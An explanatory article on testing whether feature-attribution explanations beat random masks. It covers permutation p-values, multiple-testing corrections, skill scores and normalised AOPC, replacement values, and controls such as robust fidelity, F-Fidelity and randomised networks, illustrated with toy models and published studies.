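A t-test on the differences between an explanation and many random masks for the same input can overstate significance. In the ten-part model, the pair with 2 and 0 changes the output by 2, which is 0.4 above chance. The absolute changes for random pairs have a standard deviation of 1.17, so with 100 random pairs the standard error is about 0.12 and t is about 3.4. This looks highly significant, but 17 of the 45 possible pairs do at least as well, so the true p-value is 0.38.

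The t-test here only shows that the random average is below 2. With enough draws, any explanation even slightly above average would pass.

Treating repeated measurements of one series as independent can also distort tests of a method. If Kechyn had drawn 100 random orders for each of the 30 series and treated the results as 3,000 independent gaps, the standard error could have been up to ten times too small. Pooling the results from the five seeds as if they came from 150 series would exaggerate the evidence too. The correct approach is to average the repeated measurements for each series, then test the 30 averages.

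### Testing many explanations or methods

A method that is no better than chance has a 5% probability of passing a test at the 5% level. If someone independently tests 14 such methods, the probability that at least one passes is 51%. The image study above used a stricter 1% level, but it ran 112 tests for each metric (14 methods on eight datasets), so about one would pass by luck even if none of the methods worked.

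*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a case of this error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Without a correction for the number of brain locations tested, the standard analysis found activity that appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 14 methods, the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0036. Holm's version applies this threshold only to the smallest p-value, then 0.05/13 to the next smallest, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) used Holm's version for all 21 pairwise comparisons between seven methods.

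Testing many explanations individually requires many more random masks, because correcting for multiple tests lowers the p-value each one must reach. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. The smallest possible p-value with 100 random sets is 0.0099, but the Bonferroni threshold for 75 tests is 0.00067, so no circuit could have passed individually without at least 1,499 random sets. As a group, though, the results are very strong evidence that the circuits are better than random. If they were not, on average fewer than one of the 75 would have beaten all 100 of its random sets.

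Large numbers of tests also make the b/M shortcut much more harmful. Suppose someone draws 1,000 random masks for each of the 9,982 compounds in AqSolDB, and the explanations are random. About ten explanations would beat all 1,000 masks and get a p-value of zero, which would remain significant after any correction. Phipson and Smyth describe the same problem in genetics, where testing 30,000 genes this way would produce about 30 false discoveries.

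### Choosing the mask size after seeing the results

Trying several mask sizes and reporting the best one is another form of multiple testing, and it is harder for readers to notice. The cut-off applied to soft masks can change how methods rank. In Aksoy's comparison of seven methods, LIME came fourth with a cut-off of 0.3 and first with a cut-off of 0.7, which keeps fewer pixels for most methods. Aksoy measures overlap with outlines of skin lesions rather than fidelity, but soft masks need a cut-off in both cases. Aksoy avoids choosing one by averaging over 19 cut-offs.

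The same approach works for fidelity. *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) masks the top 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of features, masks equal numbers at random, and averages the results over all six sizes and three random seeds. Full deletion curves, like Kechyn's, also remove the need to pick one size. If only one size is practical, researchers should fix it before seeing any scores, or choose it on inputs they exclude from the test.

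A researcher who still wants to report the best size can get a valid p-value by also choosing the best size for each random order of the parts. The researcher finds each random order's largest gap over all the sizes tried, then counts how many of these gaps match or exceed the explanation's largest gap. The p-value is again (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b is this count.

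## Judging how large the gap is

With enough inputs, even a trivial gap over chance becomes statistically significant. Suppose an explanation method's gaps on the 9,982 compounds in AqSolDB average 0.02 log S, with a standard deviation of 1. A t-test would find this significant at the 5% level, yet removing the atoms the method highlights changes the predicted solubility by only about 5% more than removing random atoms does. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of how large the gap is, and three are in use.

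### Difference, ratio and skill score

In the ten-part model, removing the parts worth 3 and 1 changes the output by 4. Removing a random pair changes it by 1.6 on average, and removing the best possible pair changes it by 5.

- The difference is 4 − 1.6 = 2.4.
- The ratio to chance is 4/1.6 = 2.5.
- The skill score places the result between chance and the best possible mask of the same size:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{best} - \text{random}} = \frac{4 - 1.6}{5 - 1.6} = 0.71.$$

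A skill score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means that no mask of that size scores higher.

| Named parts | Absolute change | Difference | Ratio | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.71 |
| −1.5 and −2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| 3 and −2 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 | −0.18 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | −0.47 |

For a single input and mask size, all three measures rank the masks in the same order. Their rankings can differ when the comparison involves different inputs, models or mask sizes.

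The difference, which Teufel and colleagues use, keeps the unit of the output, which helps when the unit means something. In their artificial dataset a blue triangle contributes −1, so GNNExplainer's relative fidelity of 0.78 is a little less than the size of one triangle's effect. But unlike the ratio and the skill score, the difference depends on the choice of unit and on how strongly a network responds to masks in general.

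The ratio fails when the random mean is near zero. By signed change, random pairs in the ten-part model average 0.6, so the ratio for the pair with 3 and 1 is 6.7 instead of 2.5. In the Bangalore house-price tests, random orders scored slightly below zero, so Kernel SHAP would have an insertion ratio of −31 even though it was the best method. Absolute changes can't produce a negative ratio, but their random mean can still be near zero if most parts of the input barely affect the prediction.

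A small random sample also affects the ratio more than the skill score. Ten random pairs could easily average 1.2 or 2.0 instead of 1.6. The ratio for the pair with 3 and 1 would then be 3.3 or 2.0, while its skill score would be 0.74 or 0.67.

The skill score has its own problem when the best mask scores little or no better than chance. If all ten parts are worth 0.3, every pair scores 0.6 and the skill score is zero divided by zero. A tiny gap between the best score and the random mean is worse, because that input can dominate an average. Suppose that on a second input the random mean is 0.60, the best score is 0.62 and the explanation scores 0.50. Its skill score is −5, and averaging this with 0.71 gives about −2.1. Dividing the sum of the gaps by the sum of the largest possible gaps gives a more sensible 0.67.

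Anyone who publishes the explanation's score, the random mean and the best score lets readers calculate all three measures.

### Finding the best mask

The ten-part model has few enough pairs to run them all and take the highest score. Running every set of nine atoms from a 30-atom molecule is impractical, so one has to search instead. Greedy search starts with the atom whose removal changes the output most, then keeps adding whichever atom increases the change most until the mask has nine atoms. This takes 30 + 29 + … + 22 = 234 runs. Beam search keeps the B best masks at each step instead of one. With B = 5, it takes at most 1,050 runs.

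Greedy search always finds the best masks if they are nested, meaning that the best pair contains the best single part, the best three contain the best pair, and so on. Møller and colleagues point out that a single ranking then gives the best mask at every size. The ten-part model has this property, but a model with interactions between parts may not.

Suppose the model with two backups adds 6 instead of 4 as long as at least one backup is present. Removing both changes the output by 6, which makes them the best pair. Removing only one changes nothing, so greedy search starts with the part worth 3 and ends at a score of 5. Beam search would have to keep nine of the ten single parts after the first step to find the backups.

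If the search misses the best mask, every explanation that beats chance looks better than it is. In this model random pairs average 1.73, so the pair with 3 and 1 has a skill score of 0.53. Using the greedy result as the best score would raise that to 0.69. An explanation that named the two backups would then get a skill score of 1.31, and any skill score above 1 proves that the search missed the best mask.

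One safeguard is to check the search on small inputs. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) looks for the smallest set of evidence whose removal changes a model's decision. It compares greedy search with exact search when the input is small enough, and with beam search on larger ones.

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, studied a classifier that labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They removed words from most to least important and averaged the drop in the classifier's output over all the steps. They used beam search because the sentences averaged 19 words, too many to try every order. The last three columns below are derived from their published scores.

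| Word ranking | Average drop | Difference | Ratio | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best found by search | 0.740 | 0.522 | 3.4 | 1 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.464 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.394 | 2.8 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.525 | 0.307 | 2.4 | 0.59 |
| Vanilla gradient | 0.327 | 0.109 | 1.5 | 0.21 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the other two columns, the skill scores show that LIME has little room left for improvement. They are probably slightly too high, because the search was for the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and a search for comprehensiveness alone might have exceeded 0.740.

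With a beam of 100, the search took 4.37 seconds per sentence, slightly less than LIME. Greedy search took 0.38 seconds and reached 0.717, which would give LIME a skill score of 0.93 instead of 0.89.

Zhou and Shah also considered whether a search might exploit the score by finding words that change the classifier's output only in one particular damaged sentence. When they added noise to the rankings, the searched ranking lost its advantage slightly faster than the others but remained the best on most measures. In another test, they planted telltale sentences in the reviews and retrained the classifier to rely on them. With sentences planted in both positive and negative reviews, the searched ranking put 67% of the planted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME. So the mask with a skill score of 1 isn't necessarily the most faithful one.

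### Rescaling between the lowest and highest scores

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use the lowest possible score as the reference instead of the random mean. AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve, is the average change in output as features are removed one at a time. Their normalised version is

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}},$$

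where the lowest and highest scores are those of the worst and best orders for that model and input. Edin and colleagues presented the work at the ACL conference in Vienna in July 2025.

The limits differ a lot between models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible score was around 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without accounting for these differences.

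They use four small models to show where the limits come from. Each has four features and outputs 1 when all four are present. The first two models are additive, with feature contributions of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. The third adds 0.7 if either of the first two features is present and 0.3 if either of the last two is. The fourth adds the same amounts, but only when both features in the pair are present. The chance levels below follow from these definitions.

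| Model | Lowest | Chance | Highest | Chance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, evenly spread | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Additive, one dominant feature | 0.35 | 0.625 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Either feature is enough | 0.325 | 0.417 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Both features required | 0.65 | 0.833 | 0.925 | 0.67 |

A correct ranking scores 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The differences from chance are 0.125 and 0.275, and the ratios to chance are 1.2 and 1.44. Both measures make the second explanation look better, although neither explanation could be improved. The skill score and normalised AOPC are 1 for both.

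However, the normalised AOPC that corresponds to chance varies between models. A score of 0.5 is better than chance in the third model but worse than chance in the fourth. Readers still need the random mean to tell whether an explanation beats chance, and once they have it, the skill score is easier to interpret than normalised AOPC.

Edin and colleagues tested twelve language models on five text datasets with eight explanation methods. Normalising often changed which model had the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed which method was best for a given model. On longer Yelp reviews, the rankings by sufficiency before and after normalising had a correlation of 0.47 for models and 0.97 for methods, where 1 means the same order. The method rankings changed little, as one would expect, because rescaling can't reorder the methods on a single input and can only change how much each input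 counts in the average. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising whenever a comparison involves more than one model, or to interpret a score on its own.

Computing time depends mostly on the beam size. Twelve words can be ordered in 479 million ways, but these orders share only 4,096 masks, so an exact search is manageable if each mask's output is stored. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues doubled the beam size until the limits stopped changing. A beam size of five was usually enough and took about a minute for a hundred-word text on a data-centre graphics processor, or ten minutes for 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). News articles from the AG-News dataset needed a beam size of 1,000 despite being short. The researchers suspect that some words in those articles matter only when removed together, like the backups in the ten-part model.

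### Skill scores in climate science

The skill score comes from weather forecasting, where it measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference, such as the average weather for the time of year. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (*Finding the right XAI method*, 2023) took the formula from a 1985 forecasting paper and applied it to explanations, using a random explanation as the reference.

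Their networks predict the decade from a simulated global map of a year's temperatures. To test faithfulness, they replaced the highest-ranked points in an explanation, in steps of 1% up to half the map, and recorded how often the predicted decade stayed the same. Better explanations have a smaller area under the resulting curve, and a perfect area is 0, so the skill score simplifies to one minus the ratio of the explanation's area to a random explanation's. A skill score of 0.6 means that the explanation's area was 40% of the random explanation's.

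They also masked random sets of points and measured the correlation between the change in output and the total importance the explanation gave to those points. A random explanation should have a correlation near zero, so a ratio would be useless, but the skill score still works.

Input×gradient, integrated gradients and one version of layer-wise relevance propagation had the best skill scores for faithfulness, at about 0.6. Vanilla gradient and related methods scored above chance on the first test and below it on the second. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to those methods measuring how sensitive the output is to a point rather than how much the point contributed.

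These scores are probably too pessimistic, because their "perfect" value is a theoretical limit. An area of 0 would require every map's predicted decade to change as soon as the top 1% of points were removed, and perhaps no choice of points can do that. Fidelity+ has no such limit for a regression output, so the best score has to be found by search.

*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) proposes four scores for explanations, each with a best value of 1. The fixed maximum is useful, but a random pattern doesn't necessarily score 0, so turning these into skill scores would still require measuring how random patterns score.

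A high average skill score can hide poor explanations for a small group of inputs, such as the most soluble compounds. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) reports a similar problem with surrogates, which are simple models that imitate a complicated one near a particular input. The skill score there compares surrogates with a constant prediction instead of a random explanation. In a test with two features, the surrogates had an average skill of 0.742 across all test points but only 0.258 close to the inputs they were meant to explain. Only about 4% of the test points were that close, so they hardly affected the overall average.

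### Why the ratio falls as masks grow

Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, reports ratios to chance for a fraud detector. The detector is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits transactions at random and gives higher anomaly scores to those it separates from the rest in fewer splits. The score is continuous, so judging an explanation raises the same problem as in regression. The explanations came from ExIFFI, a method that ranks features by their role in those splits.

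Ozechi replaced the top k of 376 features with their median values and measured the change as a fraction of the original score. For the top feature, this change was 23.8 times as large as for a random feature. For the top 20, it was 12.2 times as large as for 20 random ones.

The explanation doesn't get worse as k grows. Ozechi's reason for the fall is that a larger random set is more likely to include an important feature. The probability of including any particular feature rises from 0.3% with one random feature to 5.3% with 20. Meanwhile, a good ranking uses up its most important features first, so each further feature adds less. Both effects are visible in the ten-part model when one removes the parts from largest to smallest, which gives the highest possible score at every size:

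| Parts removed | Signed change | Random mean | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.6 | 4.4 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 8 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The ratio falls from 10 to 1 and the difference rises and then falls, while the skill score stays at 1 until all ten parts are removed, when it becomes undefined. If the random mean in the fraud study also grew in proportion to k, then both the explanation's own effect and the difference must have grown about tenfold between one feature and 20.

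A large ratio can also accompany a small effect. Ozechi tested whether explanations from an old model still suit models retrained on later transactions. In the second of four later periods, replacing the old explanation's top five features changed the new model's score by 2.91%, compared with 0.19% for random features. Ozechi reports a ratio of 14.9, but the difference is only 2.7 percentage points. In the fourth period, replacing the old explanation's top features had almost the same effect, but the ratio was 13.7, mainly because the mean change for random features had risen to 0.21%.

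The study has no best-mask reference, but its figures set an upper limit on the old explanation's skill score. In the second period, the new model's own explanation changed the score by 4.07%, so the best mask must change it by at least that much. The old explanation's skill score is therefore at most (2.91 − 0.19)/(4.07 − 0.19), or 0.70. This supports Ozechi's advice to generate new explanations after retraining, whereas the ratio of 14.9 alone would have suggested little need to.

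Ozechi's main finding is that explanations became less faithful as transactions changed over time, even for an unchanged model. The effect of replacing the model's top five features fell from 3.49% to 3.17%. But the effect could also fall if the model's score became less responsive to replacing any features, so the random mean for each period matters here too.

### Comparing explanations of different sizes

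Because all the raw scores and two of the three measures depend on mask size, it is safest to compare methods at the same size. Using the same k doesn't guarantee the same mask size. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares explanations made of single words, pairs of words and whole phrases, and the top three phrases usually contain more words than the top three single words. For each text, the thesis therefore counts the words in the top phrases and removes that many for every type of explanation. Its random baseline matches only the average number of words across the dataset, which is less precise than matching each text.

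Two soft masks can rank the parts of an input identically but keep different amounts of it. Suppose one method gives four words weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another gives them the squares of those weights. In a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its weight, the first method keeps 75% of the words on average and the second 58%. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) shows that this difference can inflate a method's score. It corrects for this by raising each method's weights to the power that gives every method the same average weight. Here, squaring the first method's weights makes the two masks identical.

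Any single mask size may still favour one method, as the cut-offs did in Aksoy's comparison. Huang and Chan therefore vary the share of words from 0 to 1 and use the area under the resulting curve. The curve is also worth publishing, because two methods can have equal areas when one is better for small masks and the other for large ones.

Long inputs can make these areas hard to tell apart. Edin and colleagues suggest that a model often relies on a few words of a long text, so that most removals have no effect and every reasonable ranking gets a similar average. Stopping the curve early reduces this problem, and Bommer and colleagues stop theirs at half the map.

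A skill score can also summarize a whole curve. In the ten-part model, the best deletion area is 3.59 and random orders average 0, so the skill score is an order's deletion area divided by 3.59. Removing the parts in order of absolute size (3, 2, −2, −1.5 and so on) gives an area of 1.27 and a skill score of 0.35. The score is low even though this order correctly ranks how much each part matters, because positive and negative effects cancel along the curve.

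## What the comparison with a random mask can get wrong

An explanation can beat random masks by a large and statistically significant margin and still name irrelevant parts of the input. This may happen because removing those parts disturbs the model for reasons other than their relevance, or because random masks are easy to beat. A faithful explanation may also score no better than chance, often because other parts of the input carry the same information as the parts it names.

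### Damage unrelated to importance

Removing parts of an input gives the model something unlike its training data, and the output may change for that reason alone. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, give the example of MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The group of atoms thought to be responsible, NO₂, has only two bonds, so calculating Fidelity− for a correct explanation means running the network on a two-bond graph. A network that is accurate on whole molecules may not give a sensible output for such a different input.

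Subtracting the random-mask mean corrects for the disturbance caused by masking itself only if random masks disturb the model as much as the explanation's mask does. They often don't, because explanations of molecules tend to consist of connected groups of atoms, while random masks usually cover scattered atoms.

Suppose the ten parts of the additive model form a chain, in the order 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, −0.5, −1.5, −2. Suppose also that blanking two neighbours lowers the output by an extra 3, because no training input had a gap that wide. An explanation that selects the two parts worth 0, which are neighbours, then has a signed Fidelity+ of 3. Only nine of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so the random mean rises only from 0.6 to 1.2. The explanation scores 1.8 above the random mean even though neither part contributes to the prediction.

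The comparison can also make good explanations look worse than they are. This happens if scattered holes disturb the model more than connected ones, because random masks then score too high.

### The choice of replacement value

Using the same replacement value for the explanation and the random masks keeps the comparison fair, but the result still depends on the value chosen. In *Back to the Baseline*, where "baseline" means the replacement value, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ranked more than 15 explanation methods for one image classifier by deletion score. They tried 11 replacement rules, including random noise, single colours and shuffling nearby pixels. The ranking changed so much between rules that a researcher could favour a particular method just by choosing the rule.

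They prove that this happens even in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features. Suppose one feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 1, and another has a value of 1 and a weight of 2. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 3, and setting the second to zero changes it by 2. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by an average of 0.5 for the first feature and 1 for the second. An explanation that names the first feature is therefore 0.5 above chance with zeros and 0.25 below chance with noise.

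Both results are valid because the two tests measure different things. Setting a feature to zero measures how much it contributes compared with its absence, while adding noise measures how sensitive the output is to a small shift. Methods that take the feature's value into account, such as input×gradient and integrated gradients, give the best rankings for zeros, and methods based on the gradient alone give the best rankings for noise.

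Insertion scores ranked the methods much more consistently, but Picard and colleagues don't consider this reassuring. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and on average 80% of the score came from images that were still far from the training data. In deletion tests, most of the score came from fairly normal images. An explanation therefore does well on insertion mainly by quickly bringing the image closer to the training data.

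The researchers want a replacement value that removes information while keeping the image close to the training data. The existing rules they tested did better on one of these aims only by doing worse on the other. Filling the hole with a realistic reconstruction can also fail to remove the information. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a reconstruction replaces the snow with more snow, which the classifier can still use.

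They instead search for an image that produces zero activity in the layer just before the classifier's output. This gave a better compromise than the older rules, but each model needs its own image. In earlier work, the score that combines both removal orders had ranked explanation methods consistently across 40 replacement strategies. When they tested it with more explanation methods and a broader choice of rules, its rankings were no longer entirely consistent.

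For regression, it is probably best to calculate the gap with two or three defensible replacement values. If an explanation of a solubility prediction beats a random mask when the replacement values are average atom features but not when they are zeros, the result depends as much on the replacement as on the explanation.

### Removing fewer parts

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in the paper with the MUTAG example, reduces the disturbance by removing only some of the parts named in the explanation at a time. For Fidelity+, one deletes each edge in the explanation with probability α₁, runs the model, and averages the change in its output over many deletions. For Fidelity−, one keeps the whole explanation and also keeps each other edge with probability α₂.

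Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. Setting α₁ to 0 and α₂ to 1 leaves the graph intact, so nothing is off-distribution but every explanation scores zero. Useful settings lie between these two. The paper proves that the method works for an idealised classifier that becomes less reliable as more of a graph's edges differ from those of typical graphs. For large graphs with few edges altered, the difference between the two robust scores rises with the probability that the explanation is correct.

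The chain shows why this helps. If α₁ is 0.5, two named neighbours both disappear only a quarter of the time, so the extra drop of 3 adds 0.75 to their score. The explanation with the two worthless parts then beats chance by 0.3 instead of 1.8, provided the random masks go through the same partial deletion. The pair with 3 and 2 still beats chance by 2.8.

The drawback is that genuine joint effects shrink in the same way. If removing either of two parts alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output by 4, they add only 1 to the robust score.

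### Preparing the model for missing parts

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) argue in *F-Fidelity* that partial removal isn't enough, because some models give unreliable outputs after even slight damage, and removing a share of a large mask still removes a lot. Their method also fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, so that it learns to handle missing parts. The test then removes no more than the maximum removed during fine-tuning. If fine-tuning removed up to 10% of an image, the test removes at most 10%, however large the explanation is.

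To test this, they took explanations from an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. More noise should mean a worse explanation, so the correct ranking is known in advance. They compared four measures, including removal with retraining, which trains a new model on data without the parts the explanation named. The table shows how well Fidelity+ rankings matched the correct ranking for two image datasets and two explanation methods. Scores run from 1 for the correct order to −1 for the reverse, with the sign flipped from the paper.

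| Dataset and explanation method | Plain fidelity | Retraining | Robust fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The −0.81, which matters most for random baselines, means that noisier explanations generally scored higher by plain fidelity. Zheng and colleagues report that completely random explanations sometimes beat good ones. A plausible reason is that Grad-CAM highlights smooth, connected regions, while noise scatters the removed pixels across the image. When random explanations score higher, a comparison with random masks would reject a good explanation.

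All four measures ranked the explanations perfectly by Fidelity− on both image datasets. Fidelity− was less reliable on time series from a boiler, where agreement with the correct ranking was 0.22 for plain fidelity, 0.36 for retraining, 0.53 for robust fidelity and 0.86 for F-Fidelity.

On two text tasks, film reviews and yes-or-no questions, plain fidelity ranked the explanations as well as the other measures did. The paper therefore recommends first checking how fast a model's accuracy falls when random parts of the input are missing. If accuracy falls slowly, plain fidelity is good enough.

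Both papers deal with classifiers, although one could apply the same steps to a regression model by averaging changes in its output. F-Fidelity scores explanations on the fine-tuned copy, which may rely on different parts of the input than the original model does. An explanation could therefore score lower because it describes the original model correctly, a problem the table doesn't show.

### A case where cutting up molecules obscured the result

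Pajari's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating GNN Explainer Faithfulness in Molecular Property Prediction Using Comprehensiveness and Sufficiency* (2024), compared integrated gradients with random explanations. The model, a graph network that detects benzene rings, accepted only chemically valid molecules, so Pajari split each molecule into the atoms in the explanation and the rest, and discarded any fragments that weren't valid molecules.

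The table gives average scores for 600 molecules, with Fidelity+ as a fraction of the original prediction. The last two columns show how many molecules had any usable fragments.

| Measure | Integrated gradients | Random | Scored, integrated gradients | Scored, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity+, bonds at the cut kept | 0.095 | 0.049 | 60% | 70% |
| Fidelity+, bonds at the cut removed | 0.125 | 0.088 | 99.5% | 96% |
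| Fidelity− | 0.045 | 0.050 | 80% | 96% |

Integrated gradients came out ahead on every measure, but only slightly. For Fidelity−, the gap was 0.005.

These gaps are hard to interpret in either direction. The averages for the two methods cover different molecules, so the comparison isn't paired. Where nearly all the molecules had a score, some scores depended on a single leftover atom. The random explanations also contained about half of a molecule's atoms on average and weren't matched to the size of each real explanation.

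The model was weak, with an accuracy of 75%, and it gave similar predictions for almost any fragment. For one molecule with two benzene rings, it predicted 0.537 for the whole molecule and 0.589 for the rings alone. The prediction from a perfect explanation would therefore have differed from the original by 0.052, slightly more than the average difference for random explanations.

Pajari concludes that metrics for molecular predictions should not split molecules. That seems too broad to conclude from one weak model, but the thesis does show that a small gap over chance doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is poor. Blanking atoms without deleting them, as Yuan and colleagues do, would at least have kept every molecule in the evaluation.

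### Rules that ignore the model

A uniform random mask is a weak baseline. In a linear model with zeros as replacement values, a feature's contribution is its value times its weight. Picking the features with the largest values, without looking at the weights, will usually beat random masks because large values tend to produce large contributions.

Something similar probably applies to graph networks. Blanking an atom with four neighbours directly changes the information reaching four other atoms, while blanking one at the end of a chain directly changes it for only one. A rule that always picks the atoms with the most neighbours might therefore beat random masks for almost any network, even though it explains nothing about a particular one.

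In *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, the follow-up study of the CERN collisions, a ranking made without the network's predictions beat random orders on both insertion and deletion. The concern extends beyond deliberately simple rules. Hama and colleagues cite earlier work on image classifiers which found that some explanations closely resembled the output of an edge detector, and that some hardly changed when researchers randomised the network's weights.

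The most direct control is to score a rule that ignores the model, such as picking the largest feature values, alongside the explanation. If the rule beats a random mask by 0.9 and the explanation beats it by 1.0, most of the explanation's advantage over chance requires no knowledge of the model.

### Stricter random masks

Researchers can also make the random masks more like the explanation. For molecules, they can draw a connected mask by starting at a random atom and adding random neighbours until the mask is large enough. If the explanation consists of separate groups of three and two atoms, the random mask should too.

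In the chain with the extra drop of 3, the nine neighbouring pairs have an average signed Fidelity+ of 3.56. Against that average, the pair of worthless parts scores 0.56 below chance instead of 1.8 above. The pair of parts worth 3 and 2 scores 8, still 4.4 above chance.

Growing a mask this way makes some connected groups more likely than others, so anyone reporting a p-value should describe the procedure. A small molecule may also have too few connected groups of the right size for any result to be significant.

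Another option is to match the random mask to the explanation by type of part, such as by choosing a random oxygen atom for each oxygen in the explanation, or another yes-or-no column for each yes-or-no column. This prevents an explanation from scoring better than the random mask only because the replacement values are more disruptive for one type than for another.

However, matching by type can hide a good explanation's advantage over a random mask. Polar groups raise solubility, and many of them contain oxygen, so an explanation may be good because it selects oxygen over carbon. If the explanation consists of every oxygen in the molecule, the only possible matched mask is the explanation itself, and the gap is always zero. For this reason, I would not replace the uniform baseline with a matched one.

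Reporting both gaps shows how much of an explanation's advantage comes from picking the right type of part and how much from picking the right parts within that type.

### Models with randomised weights

A different control keeps the explanation method and randomises the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on many randomly weighted copies of a network, then checking how often a copy scores at least as well as the trained network. The p-value formula is the same as for random masks, with the copies in place of the masks.

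The null hypothesis for random masks is that the explanation's parts were drawn at random, whereas for randomised networks it is that a network which has learned nothing would produce an equally good result.

The paper's experiments used probes, which are simple models that try to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, a language model. But the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer.

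In one regression example, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's representations of their names. The initial word representations explained about 45% of the variation, and they still explained about 38% after passing through layers with random weights. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the randomised ones, but anyone comparing them with guessing would have credited the network with a lot of information that was already in its input.

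This test can reject a faithful explanation mask. A good explanation method should also work on a randomised network, because that network relies on some parts of its input too. If the ten contributions in the additive model are shuffled, a correct explanation of the shuffled model consists of whichever parts are now worth 3 and 2, and its gap is as large as before. The original explanation would therefore fail the test, even though it is perfectly faithful.

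Scoring a randomised network's explanation on the trained network is more informative. If it scores as well as the trained network's explanation, the mask probably reflects the input or the architecture rather than what the network learned. Scoring both masks on the same network also keeps their gaps in the same unit. A randomised regression network may produce outputs on a completely different scale, so its own gaps are a poor guide to the trained network's.

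### Parts that carry the same information

A faithful explanation can score below a random mask when the model has a backup. In the version of the ten-part model with two backups, an explanation that names only one of them has a Fidelity+ of 0, because the other compensates when the named one is removed. A random single part averages 1.1, measured by absolute change.

Including both backups in the explanation solves the problem here, because removing them together changes the output by 4, which is 2.3 more than removing a random pair does. But with three backups, a mask of two would still score 0. Larger masks help only if the explanation includes every backup, and many explanation methods are designed to find the shortest explanation that works.

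Fidelity− has the opposite weakness. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Keeping A alone, B alone, or both reproduces the output perfectly, so Fidelity− gives all three explanations the same score. Preferring the shortest explanation still leaves a tie between A and B.

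More varied interventions can break the tie. When the input is 0, forcing either A or B to 1 changes the output, which shows that the model uses both. A comparable check for an explanation mask is to remove a part after removing its suspected backup. In the ten-part model, removing the second backup after the first lowers the output by 4.

However, nobody knows at first which parts of a large network need to be tested together. The paper also describes cases in language models where switching off a component that seems important has little effect because other components compensate.

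### Removal with retraining

Retraining avoids off-distribution inputs more thoroughly than the other remedies, because the new model learns from data with the same parts missing. Hama and colleagues tried it on the Bangalore house prices and the CERN collisions. They ranked the features of each data point with Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. They replaced the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% with averages or most common values, retraining the network each time and measuring its prediction error on held-out data.

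The error rose almost linearly as features were removed, so removing the supposedly most important features raised it about as much as removing the others. With good rankings, the error should have risen steeply at first and then levelled off. Ranking by absolute importance also did hardly any better than ranking by signed importance, although the sign should not matter for prediction error.

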